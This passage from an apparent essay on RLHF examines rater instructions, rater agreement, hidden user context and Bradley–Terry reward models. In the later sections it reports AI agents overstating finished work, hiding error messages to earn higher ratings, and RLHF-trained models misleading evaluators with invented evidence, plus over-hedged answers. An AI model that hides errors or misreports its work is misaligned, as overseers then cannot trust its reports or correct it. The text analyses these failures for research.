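Some projects have deliberately kept instructions loose. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) notes that Anthropic largely let the raters for an early RLHF dataset use their own intuitions about what "helpfulness" and "harmlessness" meant, hoping that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for lighter checking. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 people on a graduate computer science course judge 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's data. The participants first had an hour of training, with examples that touched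 on helpfulness, harmlessness and made-up facts. The researchers then asked them to judge "quality", which they left undefined to allow for personal interpretation.

Commercial instructions are often much more detailed. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, Lambert describes intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities, which a developer and a data vendor agree on before work starts. A typical contract might run for six weeks, and developers expect to throw out more of the data from the first weeks, which are partly for calibration. The documents mostly stay private. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF and reports that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. His example of published instructions is still the set that OpenAI released for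 InstructGPT in 2022.

OpenAI's document suggests that detailed instructions still require judgment. The published excerpt comes from the final evaluation of InstructGPT, not the labeling of its training data. For most tasks, it ranks truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness, unless one output is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task is not in a high-stakes domain such as medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, raters should ask which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help them. A rater who follows these instructions still has to decide what counts as "much more" and "only slightly less", and whether answering a question about a bruise counts as high-stakes medical advice.

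So real raters are never pure checkers, and specific and loose instructions differ only in degree. The difference matters most when a case arises that the designers did not foresee. A specific rule settles the case in advance, perhaps badly, while a loose instruction leaves it to the rater. Validation exists largely to find such cases. Lambert points out that developers often would not think to give raters criteria that cover some biases, such as sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily).

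Vague wording creates its own problem, which Coyne calls fragmentation. If the instructions do not make the rater's role clear, some raters will guess at company policy while others consult their own values or their community's. His example is OpenAI's instruction to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and he suggests that such wording may partly explain why raters often disagree. However, all 19 raters who answered a survey by OpenAI agreed that the instructions had made clear what they were supposed to do. This is only weak evidence against Coyne, because raters who interpret an instruction differently may each find their own interpretation obvious.

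### Whether raters apply the purpose of an instruction

A defender of RLHF could reply to this dilemma that sensible raters do not apply rules mechanically. A conscientious rater would see that the rule about doctors exists to protect people with serious symptoms, and would pick the short answer about the bruise. The designers would then get the benefits of detailed instructions without the rigidity.

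Buyl and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on this. They study "alignment discretion", the latitude raters have in deciding which output is better, and compare raters with judges, who also apply general principles to unforeseen cases. They took 21 principles for chatbots, on matters such as helpfulness, cruelty and free speech, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o decide which output, if either, each principle favoured in each pair from two public datasets. The principles are in consensus when at least one favours an output and none favours the other. A rater who picks the other output has, in their terms, used discretion arbitrarily.

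In the harmlessness portion of Anthropic's dataset, the human choice went against a consensus 28.9% of the time. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for different qualities, the rate was 14.4% for general preference, 14.0% for safety and 20.0% for helpfulness.

Conscientious raters could have produced these figures for several reasons. The raters were not working from these 21 principles, which Buyl and colleagues borrowed from another project. A consensus can also rest on a single principle while the other 20 are neutral, so a rater may have had a good reason to choose differently. GPT-4o's reading of a principle is also a judgment, as Buyl and colleagues acknowledge. Finally, some of the disagreement must be noise. If the raters were as inconsistent as the people who twice judged answers to their own ChatGPT queries, they would go against even a perfect statement of their own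 purposes about 20% of the time. The PKU-SafeRLHF figures therefore need no further explanation, and the Anthropic figure exceeds that rate only modestly.

The 15% to 20% of pairs on which the principles conflicted pose a bigger difficulty for the reply. A rater who understands the purpose of every instruction still has to decide which purpose should take priority. In the Anthropic data, raters gave most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. They gave least weight to being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech. That order suits data meant to reduce harm, and the designers might well endorse it. But no principle took priority every time, and the data don't include raters' reasons for overriding a principle in a particular case.

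Judges who depart from the letter of a law usually have to give reasons, which a higher court can review, but a rater only selects an output. If the rater picks the short answer about the bruise, the designers cannot tell whether the rater saw the purpose of the rule, forgot the rule or just likes short answers. A conscientious rater can thus improve the model without changing the specification. The rater has discovered that the rule is wrong for bruises, which validation should reveal, but the discovery is recorded only as a training label. The designers learn of it only if the rater mentions it in the chat room or someone examines the comparisons in which raters broke the rule.

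### What instructions got wrong

An accident in an early experiment showed how strongly rater instructions can affect a model. When Ziegler and colleagues collected comparisons of story continuations meant to be cheerful, they told raters to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative and never to choose it. In one training run, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write what raters had been rejecting. The same bug also kept the text fluent. The model soon produced only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening, so the reward model had clearly learned the instruction from the raters' choices.

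Because rater instructions have such a strong influence, a poor one can do real damage. InstructGPT's raters put helpfulness to the user first when they labeled training data. For the final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues had them put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The researchers knew they were training the model on one standard and judging it by another. They left the problem to later work because a model that puts harmlessness first has to refuse some requests, the right refusals depend on the application, and the model might learn to refuse innocent requests as well. The resulting models mostly did what users asked, even when it could cause harm. When the researchers explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

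Better raters could not have solved this problem, because raters who followed their training instructions perfectly would have been, in program synthesis terms, sound oracles for the wrong specification. When the priorities changed, the researchers expected the same team to apply whichever standard the current instructions set, so the raters did not bring one fixed standard of their own to the work.

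Ouyang and colleagues suspect that another instruction, to reward epistemic humility (a willingness to admit uncertainty), led InstructGPT to hedge too much. When they asked it what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed factors such as the cannonball's density. They point out that the pumpkin would probably explode. They think raters tended to reward hedged outputs and the reward model picked this up. This explanation is plausible but untested, because they did not train a comparison model without the instruction. Each rater's choices could have been reasonable, since a hedge is often right when a question is uncertain, but the reward model may have learned that raters like hedges without learning when they like them.

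Sometimes an omission in the instructions does the damage. Ziegler and colleagues also trained models to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. They told raters that a good summary is useful, states the important points accurately and makes sense on its own, and that a bad one includes information missing from the text. They did not tell raters to penalize copying. After training on 60,000 human labels, the model copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles.

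A sentence copied from an article usually stays true. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found 26 and 29 of the copying model's accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human summaries. But the researchers wanted more than accuracy, and they concluded that the raters had evaluated something different from the quality they had in mind. They suspected that some raters looked for copied sentences as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. The instructions asked for "a good summary in general", so raters who applied the purpose of the task could have rated copied summaries lower. Most apparently did not, which is evidence against relying on conscientious raters to fill gaps in the instructions.

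But the raters may have been right about the news articles. Stiennon and colleagues later found that their own raters preferred an article's first three sentences to the human-written summary. When the researchers checked by hand, they generally agreed with the raters. So poor human summaries may explain some of the 84%.

In the 2019 experiment, raters preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the human-written summary 97% of the time. In 2020, raters received fuller instructions, practice examples and regular feedback, and simple copying did poorly in human evaluations of Reddit summaries. Stiennon and colleagues had also filtered the posts and restricted the length of the summaries, so the training of raters may not account for the whole change. Still, the results suggest that designers can substantially change the standard raters apply once they know what was missing. They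 learned this by reading the model's outputs, because the raters' choices had not revealed the problem.

### How often raters and researchers agree

Developers often use agreement rates as evidence that their instructions worked. When Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four outputs, two of the researchers agreed about 60% of the time. The paper's main text reports 38% agreement between researchers and raters for story continuations and 46% for Reddit summaries. An appendix gives those figures for agreement between raters, and 44% and 38% for agreement between researchers and raters. In both versions, raters agreed with the researchers much less often than the researchers agreed with each other.

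Later papers report much higher agreement. Stiennon and colleagues report that raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Agreement was 77.3% within a separate group who had not passed a screening test or supplied any training data.

These later figures are for choices between two outputs, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Two people who choose at random will agree 25% of the time with four options and 50% of the time with two. Picking the best of four also means comparing each output with three others. A rough correction is to calculate the share of possible agreement beyond chance that people achieved, which is (observed − chance) / (1 − chance).

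| Who was compared | Options | Observed agreement | Share of possible agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers, 2019 | 4 | 61–62% | 48–49% |
| Researcher and rater, 2019 (all published figures) | 4 | 38–46% | 17–28% |
| Two researchers, 2020 | 2 | 73% | 46% |
| Researcher and rater, 2020 | 2 | 77% | 54% |
| Two InstructGPT raters, 2022 | 2 | 72.6% | 45% |
| Two unscreened raters, 2022 | 2 | 77.3% | 55% |

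Even after the correction, the studies are not equivalent, because people compared different outputs in each and Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons where either person was indifferent. Still, the researchers seem to have agreed with one another about as much in 2020 as in 2019, while the raters went from well below that level to roughly matching it. We would expect this pattern if the closer teaching worked.

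Screening may have contributed less than teaching. The unscreened raters agreed with one another at least as often as the screened ones, and Stiennon and colleagues found that excluding raters with poorer agreement did not make their reward model more accurate. Screening could still have helped in ways that agreement does not measure, such as finding people who notice offensive text.

The designers did not fully share a standard, so even perfect teaching could not have made raters agree with all of them on every pair. Researchers on the same project disagreed on about a quarter of the pairs. When they discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%, perhaps because they pointed out errors that a colleague had missed or because somebody gave way. Raters had a chat room for hard cases, but most comparisons went to a single rater, so a disagreement would usually have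 gone unnoticed.

Raters can agree often without being told what to look for, so high agreement does not establish that they learned a standard from anyone. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, students with no definition of quality could choose either response or neither. They gave the same answer on 59% of pairs and opposite preferences on 19%. Excluding pairs where someone had no preference, they agreed roughly three-quarters of the time, about as often as OpenAI's raters did with detailed instructions. The students may have had similar tastes, and their pairs may have been easier to judge than OpenAI's.

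Designers also influence the answers, intentionally or not, when they choose a question format. Dsouza and Kovatchev had the participants score each response separately as well as choose between responses, and the preferences implied by the scores matched the direct choices on only 60% of pairs. Only about a quarter of the pairs that strongly divided people in one format also did so in the other.

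## What raters cannot see

Even a rater who has learned the designers' standard perfectly can apply it only to what is on the screen. Suppose a user asks how much ibuprofen an adult can take in a day, and one output gives the usual limit in a sentence. That answer is good for most people but dangerous for someone with kidney disease, and the rater cannot tell which of them asked.

A rater usually has only the prompt, the outputs and a few minutes to compare them, and often lacks the specialist knowledge to check them. The person who asked knows why they asked and what they will do with the answer. The designers may know which product the model will run in, and they can look up what the model did before it answered. These differences mostly affect how well comparisons meet the conditions-of-use test.

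### What InstructGPT's raters did not know

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their raters, who had to infer what OpenAI's customers wanted, could read a prompt differently from how the user meant it. They told raters to skip prompts whose purpose was very unclear, which kept bad guesses out of the data but also removed the cases where finding out what the user wanted was most necessary. Raters also could not see the contexts in which prompts and outputs would appear.

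The researchers ran into this problem early in the project, when they asked raters whether each output was "potentially harmful". They dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the outputs. Toxic text from a chatbot could hurt someone, but the same text could help a developer train a toxicity detector. The prompts came from a web page where customers tried out models, not from finished products, so in some cases even the customer may not have settled on a use.

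Instead of the harm question, raters answered narrower ones, such as whether an output contained violent content, denigrated a protected class or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. This was probably sensible, since guesses about use would have been very noisy. But it replaced a question about what outputs would do in the world with questions most of which a rater can answer from the text. The researchers moved from validation towards verification because they could not tell raters the conditions in which outputs would be used.

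Raters' lack of expertise was a smaller problem for InstructGPT, partly because the researchers generally told raters to skip tasks they did not know enough to judge. Some raters, though, used a translation service to evaluate simple instructions in languages they did not speak.

### How much context changes a judgment

Recent studies give some idea of how much judges miss when they don't know the user. In the exploratory study *Safe for Whom?* (2025), evaluators scored health and finance advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For highly vulnerable users, evaluators who did not know the user's circumstances rated the advice 5 out of 7 for safety, while those who did rated the same advice 3 out of 7.

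*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) scored responses in real conversations from four countries in the Global South, first without any information about the user and then with a profile of the user's lasting health conditions. Depending on the country, the profile lowered the score for 34% to 41% of conversations and raised it for only 12% to 14%. About a quarter of the conversations that had seemed low-risk turned out to be high-risk, while fewer than 10% of those that had seemed high-risk turned out to be low-risk.

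The lopsidedness of the change is a bigger problem than its size, because judges who lack the profile will all tend to be too lenient, so adding more of them will not help. The figures may not carry over to other qualities. Information about a person's health tends to reveal dangers but might have little effect on judgments of clarity or style. The conversations in this comparison were also riskier than average. In India, 29.3% of them were high-risk even without the profile, compared with 21.5% of the full set.

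When a model acts on a computer, a rater may see only the model's account of what it did. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception in AI agents, describes a coding agent that correctly diagnosed a defect, ran limited tests and then wrote a report that overstated how much of the work it had finished and did not match the files in its workspace. A rater who read only the report could not have noticed this. The benchmark's instructions pressured the agent to report success, so the case does not show how often agents overstate their work without such pressure.

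### Rating what seems to have happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns when raters see only part of what a model does. Let s stand for everything that happened, and G(s) for how good it really was by the rater's own standard. The rater sees only an observation O(s), such as a log file, and forms a belief B about what might have produced it. The rater then values the output at its average worth under that belief:

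G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′), summed over every possible course of events s′

The more one output's G_obs exceeds another's, the more likely the rater is to pick it. If the rater sees everything, G_obs equals G, and enough comparisons determine which policy is best. If the rater doesn't see everything, standard RLHF trains the policy to maximize the average of G_obs, which measures how good its work looks. The model optimistically assumes that raters know what they want and that the only noise in their choices is random. Any systematic failure therefore comes from what they can see and how they interpret it.

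A rater can overestimate an output (G_obs is higher than G) or underestimate it. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a trained policy with the policy that is truly best:

- Deceptive inflation: the trained policy looks better on average, and raters overestimate it more.
- Overjustification: the trained policy is worse on average, and raters underestimate it less. It has spent effort on proving its worth that it should have spent on the task. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who uses the whole of a weekly meeting to go through last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

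They prove that if observations depend only on what happened, without randomness, and RLHF prefers a policy that is not truly the best, that policy must show at least one of these failures. The reason is short. For any policy,

average rating = average true value + average overestimation − average underestimation

The policy that RLHF prefers has a higher average rating than the best policy but a lower true value. So raters must overestimate it more, or underestimate it less, than they do the best policy. Either can happen without the model intending anything, because training makes highly rated behaviour more likely.

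### Hiding an error and fixing it

A small example shows how this can happen with a reasonable rater. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent installs software and can add a command that discards error messages. The version here also lets the agent repair the error and uses invented numbers. The rater sees only the log. When a short log shows no error, the rater assigns probability q to the agent having hidden one.

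| What happened | What the log shows | True value | Rating if q = 10% | Rating if q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installation worked, short log | Nothing wrong | 10 | 8.5 | 7 |
| Installation worked, long log | Every step, at tedious length | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Error, which the agent repaired | The error and a slow repair | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Error, which the agent hid | Nothing wrong | −5 | 8.5 | 7 |

With q at 10%, a short clean log is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−5) = 8.5 to the rater. A repaired error is worth 8, because the rater can see that the repair took time. So hiding the error earns a higher rating than fixing it, even though the user ends up with software that doesn't work.

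This can happen even if the rater isn't naive. Suppose one installation in ten runs into an error. If the agent always hides errors, 10% of its clean logs conceal one. A rater who suspects exactly that gives an average rating of 8.5, which equals the average true value. Repairing errors would raise the average true value to 9.8, but it would lower the average rating to 8.45 if the rater remained just as suspicious of clean logs. Training would therefore reward the agent for continuing to hide errors.

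A more suspicious rater creates a different problem. With q at 20%, a clean short log is worth only 7, so the agent does better to repair errors and to print a long log whenever an installation works, to prove that nothing went wrong. The user now gets working software every time, along with a lot of unwanted text, and the average true value is 8. By these numbers, that is slightly worse than a trusting rater and an agent that hides its errors. If the rater could see the discarded error messages, the ratings would match the true values and neither problem would arise.

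Lang and colleagues trained agents in simulated versions of their two examples. In one, the theory predicted exactly where the agents switched between hiding errors and showing them. In the other, its predictions held in all but four settings.

### Correcting for what raters believed

If a rater's answers reflect mistaken beliefs about what happened, developers could try to model those beliefs and correct for them. In the example, a learner that knows q is 10% can work out that 0.9 times the value of a clean installation plus 0.1 times the value of a hidden error equals 8.5. The true values, 10 and −5, fit this equation, but so do 7 and 22, which would make a hidden error the best outcome. The learner cannot tell which pair is right unless the two outcomes look different to the rater in some other comparison.

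Lang and colleagues call the remaining uncertainty the ambiguity, and show that it can be large even with unlimited comparisons and a perfect model of the rater. In some settings it disappears, and then small mistakes in the belief model cause only small mistakes in the inferred values. They tested the idea in four toy cases with a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. A version that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three cases, though the researchers attribute one of those to luck.

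*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) discusses a simpler correction for cases where raters understand everything they see but do not see everything. If the reward model reads the full record while the rater saw only the log, it will learn to score hidden errors as highly as clean installations. The paper proposes training the reward model on only what the rater saw. In theory, it could then generalize to full records and penalize errors that the rater would have penalized if the log had shown them. This would not help with errors that the log did show but that were too technical for the rater to recognize.

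Raters' real beliefs are also harder to model than a single probability. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) points out that raters judge a step partly by what they expect the model to do next. A rater might prefer a risky route because they assume the trained agent will follow it perfectly, when it will actually make mistakes. In a human study, the researchers changed people's preferences by priming them with different beliefs about an agent's abilities. So a belief model that fits one group of raters may stop fitting once they learn more about the system.

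Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, object that these methods need someone to specify the possible beliefs by hand, which does not extend to open-ended tasks in ordinary language. Lang and colleagues accept a version of this point, since nobody forms beliefs about the whole state of a complex environment. For now, belief models are more useful for explaining errors in comparisons than for correcting them. Even a perfect belief model would only let researchers interpret the rater's answers correctly, without giving the rater any new information about what the user needs.

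### An experiment on misleading evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training against imperfect judges makes a model better at fooling people. They used two tasks where they could check whether the model's answers were correct. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs to solve difficult problems.

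The researchers used RLHF to train models of about seven billion parameters. For the passages, they used one reward model fitted to human judgments of similar arguments and another fitted to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. They had too few human judgments of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated their evaluators, who tended to check programs with a couple of simple tests.

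They then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge outputs from before and after RLHF, without telling them which were which. Readers had three minutes per question and programmers had ten. Both groups earned more money for correct judgments. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
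|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three conditions. The evaluators kept up their effort, since readers used their full three minutes both times and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs. But the trained models' errors were harder to catch. Their arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and included more convincing invented evidence, and their programs were harder to read. One of these programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

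The results fit the theory of deceptive inflation closely, but a later review of the code, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025), found serious problems with the training. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could not tell whether an answer about it was right. The model in training received only the first 482 tokens, which by GPT-4o's estimate left out information needed to answer the question in 86% to 88% of cases. Under these conditions, the model could learn little from training except how to sound right.

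Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passages, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They also found that about 30% of the problem descriptions in the programming task were missing their endings, but they did not repeat that task or the human study.

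According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they limited the information by design, because human evaluators often lack full information too. That is true of many raters, but the paper did not mention this limit, which changes what the experiment shows. People did approve more wrong answers from these models. It is much less clear whether ordinary RLHF produces such models, and Chandna and colleagues' result suggests that it can make a model more accurate when the judge and the model both have the relevant text. They do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

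### Better checking

Many of the evaluators' mistakes probably came from lack of time. A passage of 5,000 tokens is perhaps 3,700 words, which hardly anyone can read in three minutes. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the benchmark's correct answers, so people can find them. But Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or compare evaluators of different skill, so their experiment cannot show how much a longer limit or more skilled evaluators would help. They regard untimed experts as too expensive for large-scale training.

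AI assistance is cheaper and better studied. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models at OpenAI to critique code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and the models caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless". They sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, but contractors working with the models did this less often than the models alone and caught about as many real bugs.

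The form of the assistance matters. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, majorities of raters 80.6%, and an AI fact-checker with a search engine 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, majorities of raters were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the raters' majority verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

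Showing raters the search results and quotations the AI had found raised the total to 91.3%. Also showing them its verdict and confidence made them rely on the AI too much. But as raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and assistance that pointed them towards an answer made them worse.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found less benefit from AI help on a wider range of tasks. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on subjects such as deception, bias and unsafe actions by agents. Majorities of three raters were right 62.5% of the time without help, 61.7% with three candidate answers from an AI, and 64.5% with an AI that split the task into parts and filled in those it was confident about.

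The averages hardly moved because assisted raters did better on items the AI got right and worse on items it got wrong. On the items it got wrong, unassisted raters were right about 36% of the time, and assisted raters about 21%. Assisted raters were also worse at recognizing unsafe plans by agents. Their accuracy was 81.2% or 84.9%, depending on the type of help, compared with 89.7% without it. Shi and colleagues caution that they compared conditions observationally, so the assistance may not have caused all of the difference.

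If it did, that is a problem for the test of independence. Human raters are most valuable where the AI is wrong, because there they add something the AI could not have supplied. An assisted rater can be more accurate on average and still contribute less. The problem could be worse if the assistant is closely related to the model in training, because the mistakes the rater misses would then tend to be mistakes the model also makes.

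### Information about use

None of this help would have let OpenAI keep its question about potential harm. A rater with a pharmacology degree, a search engine and plenty of time could check the ibuprofen dose very reliably and still not know who had asked. Time, expertise and critiques make checking more accurate, and access to logs and files deals with hidden errors by letting raters see what the model did. But to judge whether an answer suits its use, the rater also needs to know something about the user.

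*Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) tries to supply the missing context by attaching follow-up questions and answers to a vague prompt. These tell an evaluator, for example, what the user already understands and why they are asking. The added context raised agreement between evaluators by 3 to 10 percentage points and in some cases changed which of two models was preferred. In those cases, evaluators without context had been choosing the wrong model for the users described.

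Raters can read any circumstances that users mention in the prompt, but *Safe for Whom?* found that the context people would realistically disclose was not enough, particularly for vulnerable users. Someone with kidney disease who does not know it affects which painkillers are safe has no reason to mention it.

The contexts in *Contextualized Evaluations* are synthetic, which makes them easy to produce in large numbers but limits what they can reveal. ISO's notes allow simulated conditions of use, so judging answers for invented users can count towards validation if those users resemble real ones. Developers could, for instance, have raters compare the same two answers for a healthy adult and for a kidney patient, but only if someone has thought to include kidney patients.

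## How comparisons become a fixed scorer, and what training does to it

Suppose a rater compares two answers about ibuprofen with a kidney patient in mind and picks the one that warns about kidney disease. The training data record the prompt, the two answers and which one won. Unless the prompt mentions the patient's kidneys, the data don't show that the rater was judging for such a patient. The developers then fit a reward model to these data, and that model has to score answers for healthy adults too.

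### Fitting scores to choices

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts the results of pairwise contests into scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the version that RLHF uses. Let x stand for the prompt, y₁ and y₂ for two outputs, and r(x, y) for the score of output y on that prompt. The probability that a rater prefers y₁ is

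P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here exp is the exponential function, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) converts any number z into a probability. Two outputs with equal scores each win half the time. An output that leads by one point wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by three points wins 95%.

To make a reward model, developers usually take a language model, add a final layer that produces a single number, and adjust the network until the raters' recorded choices are as probable as possible under this formula. If y_w is the output that won a comparison and y_l the one that lost, the loss for that comparison is

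loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The loss is 0.29 if the reward model gave the winner a 75% chance, and 1.39 if it gave the winner 25%. Training reduces the average loss over all the comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, says that the Bradley–Terry model is useful because it yields a simple loss, not because it captures every source of variation in preferences.

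If 75% of raters prefer output A to output B, the best-fitting gap between the two outputs' scores is ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.1 points. This assumes that many raters judge the same pair. In practice most pairs get one vote, so the data for each of those pairs is unanimous and the loss on it keeps falling as the gap grows. The reward model learns a moderate gap only because it also has to fit similar pairs where the vote went the other way.

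### What the fit leaves out

The loss has no term for the rater's reason, so a preference based on seeing the purpose of a rule counts the same as one based on just liking short answers. The loss also has no term for the rater's doubt. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that a preference held with 51% confidence and one held with 99% confidence become the same label.

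The loss also leaves out the rater's identity. Suppose A beats B in three comparisons out of four. Every rater might find the two outputs close and pick A three times in four, or a quarter of the raters might have a firm objection to A that the designers would want to know about. The fitted score gap is ln 3 in both cases.

Developers could keep some of this information by recording how strongly raters felt or giving the reward model an identifier for each rater. But the score can reflect facts outside the prompt and output, such as the user's health or what happened after the user took the advice, only through their correlations with the text.

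### Raters who apply different criteria

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information "hidden context", meaning whatever affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. They found that when raters apply different criteria and the developers pool their answers, the standard fit ranks outputs by a voting rule called the Borda count, which is the average probability that an output beats the other outputs.

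Suppose a user who has lost a key asks how to get through a locked door. One output explains how to pick the lock, another suggests calling a locksmith, and a third refuses to help. Sixty percent of the raters judge helpfulness and rank the outputs in that order. The other 40% judge safety and rank the locksmith first, the refusal second and the lock-picking last.

| Output | Beats lock-picking | Beats locksmith | Beats refusal | Borda count |
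|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock-picking | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Locksmith | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model will score the locksmith suggestion highest, although 60% of raters prefer the lock-picking instructions to it. If the developers drop the refusal from the data, the instructions come out ahead, 60% to 40%. So the order of the top two depends on whether the comparisons include the refusal, which every rater ranks below the locksmith suggestion. No rater or designer decided on that suggestion as a compromise, though it may well be a sensible one.

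The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to assign any scores, so real reward models will follow the rule only roughly. A counterpart to the theorem shows that if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every output, the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average value, so pooling is fairly harmless when raters are merely careless.

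Combining different people's comparisons does more damage when a few people have much more at stake than the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. Suppose that mentioning the grants makes an answer one point less valuable to 80% of users and twenty points more valuable to the other 20%. The average value rises by 3.2 points, but 80% of users prefer the answer that leaves the grants out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited comparisons.

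They also tested the problem on Anthropic's early dataset, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They fitted one reward model to each part and one to both, then had each score pairs of responses to "jailbreak" prompts, written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of pairs, the harmlessness model in 3.7%, and the combined model in 25.1%. The harmlessness model was no better than chance at predicting which responses raters found helpful.

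Some of the lost information could be recovered. Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted models that assign each response a range of possible scores, and the ranges were wider when the data mixed the two criteria. When they judged each response by the very bottom of its range, one of these models preferred the harmful response in only 13.4% of pairs and predicted helpfulness nearly as well as the combined model. So a developer can learn from the comparisons that raters disagreed about something, but not which raters to follow.

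### How well reward models predict people

A reward model can score very well on one benchmark and poorly at predicting ordinary people's choices. *WildReward* (2026) lists two public reward models that get 90.2% and 94.3% of pairs right on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark. On the human-preference part of another benchmark, PPE, they get 61.0% and 63.6%, where guessing would get 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor to RewardBench with new prompts collected from people, and reward models scored about 20 points lower on it.

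*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced the PPE benchmark, found that among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse language models after RLHF. According to the summary in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026), accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor of RLHF outcomes among the measures the 2024 paper compared.

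Some reward models do better. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on votes from a site where people compare chatbots, excluding ties. Accuracy varied by subject, from 71.5% to 87.5% for the proprietary model and from 57.3% to 70.8% for the public one.

Nobody should expect a reward model to predict every vote, since even OpenAI's trained raters agreed with one another on only about three pairs in four. A model that predicts 75% of votes may summarize raters' opinions about as well as a single score can, while one that predicts 60% clearly falls short of that. But even the 75% is an average over ordinary outputs, and training favors high-scoring outputs, so it does not sample the reward model's errors at random.

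### From a majority to near certainty

During reinforcement learning, the policy π (the model in training) should earn a high reward without moving too far from the starting model ρ. The usual objective is to maximize

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ ρ)

where the average is over prompts and the policy's own outputs. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) over those outputs, and the number β sets how heavily it counts. Rafailov and colleagues give the policy that maximizes this exactly:

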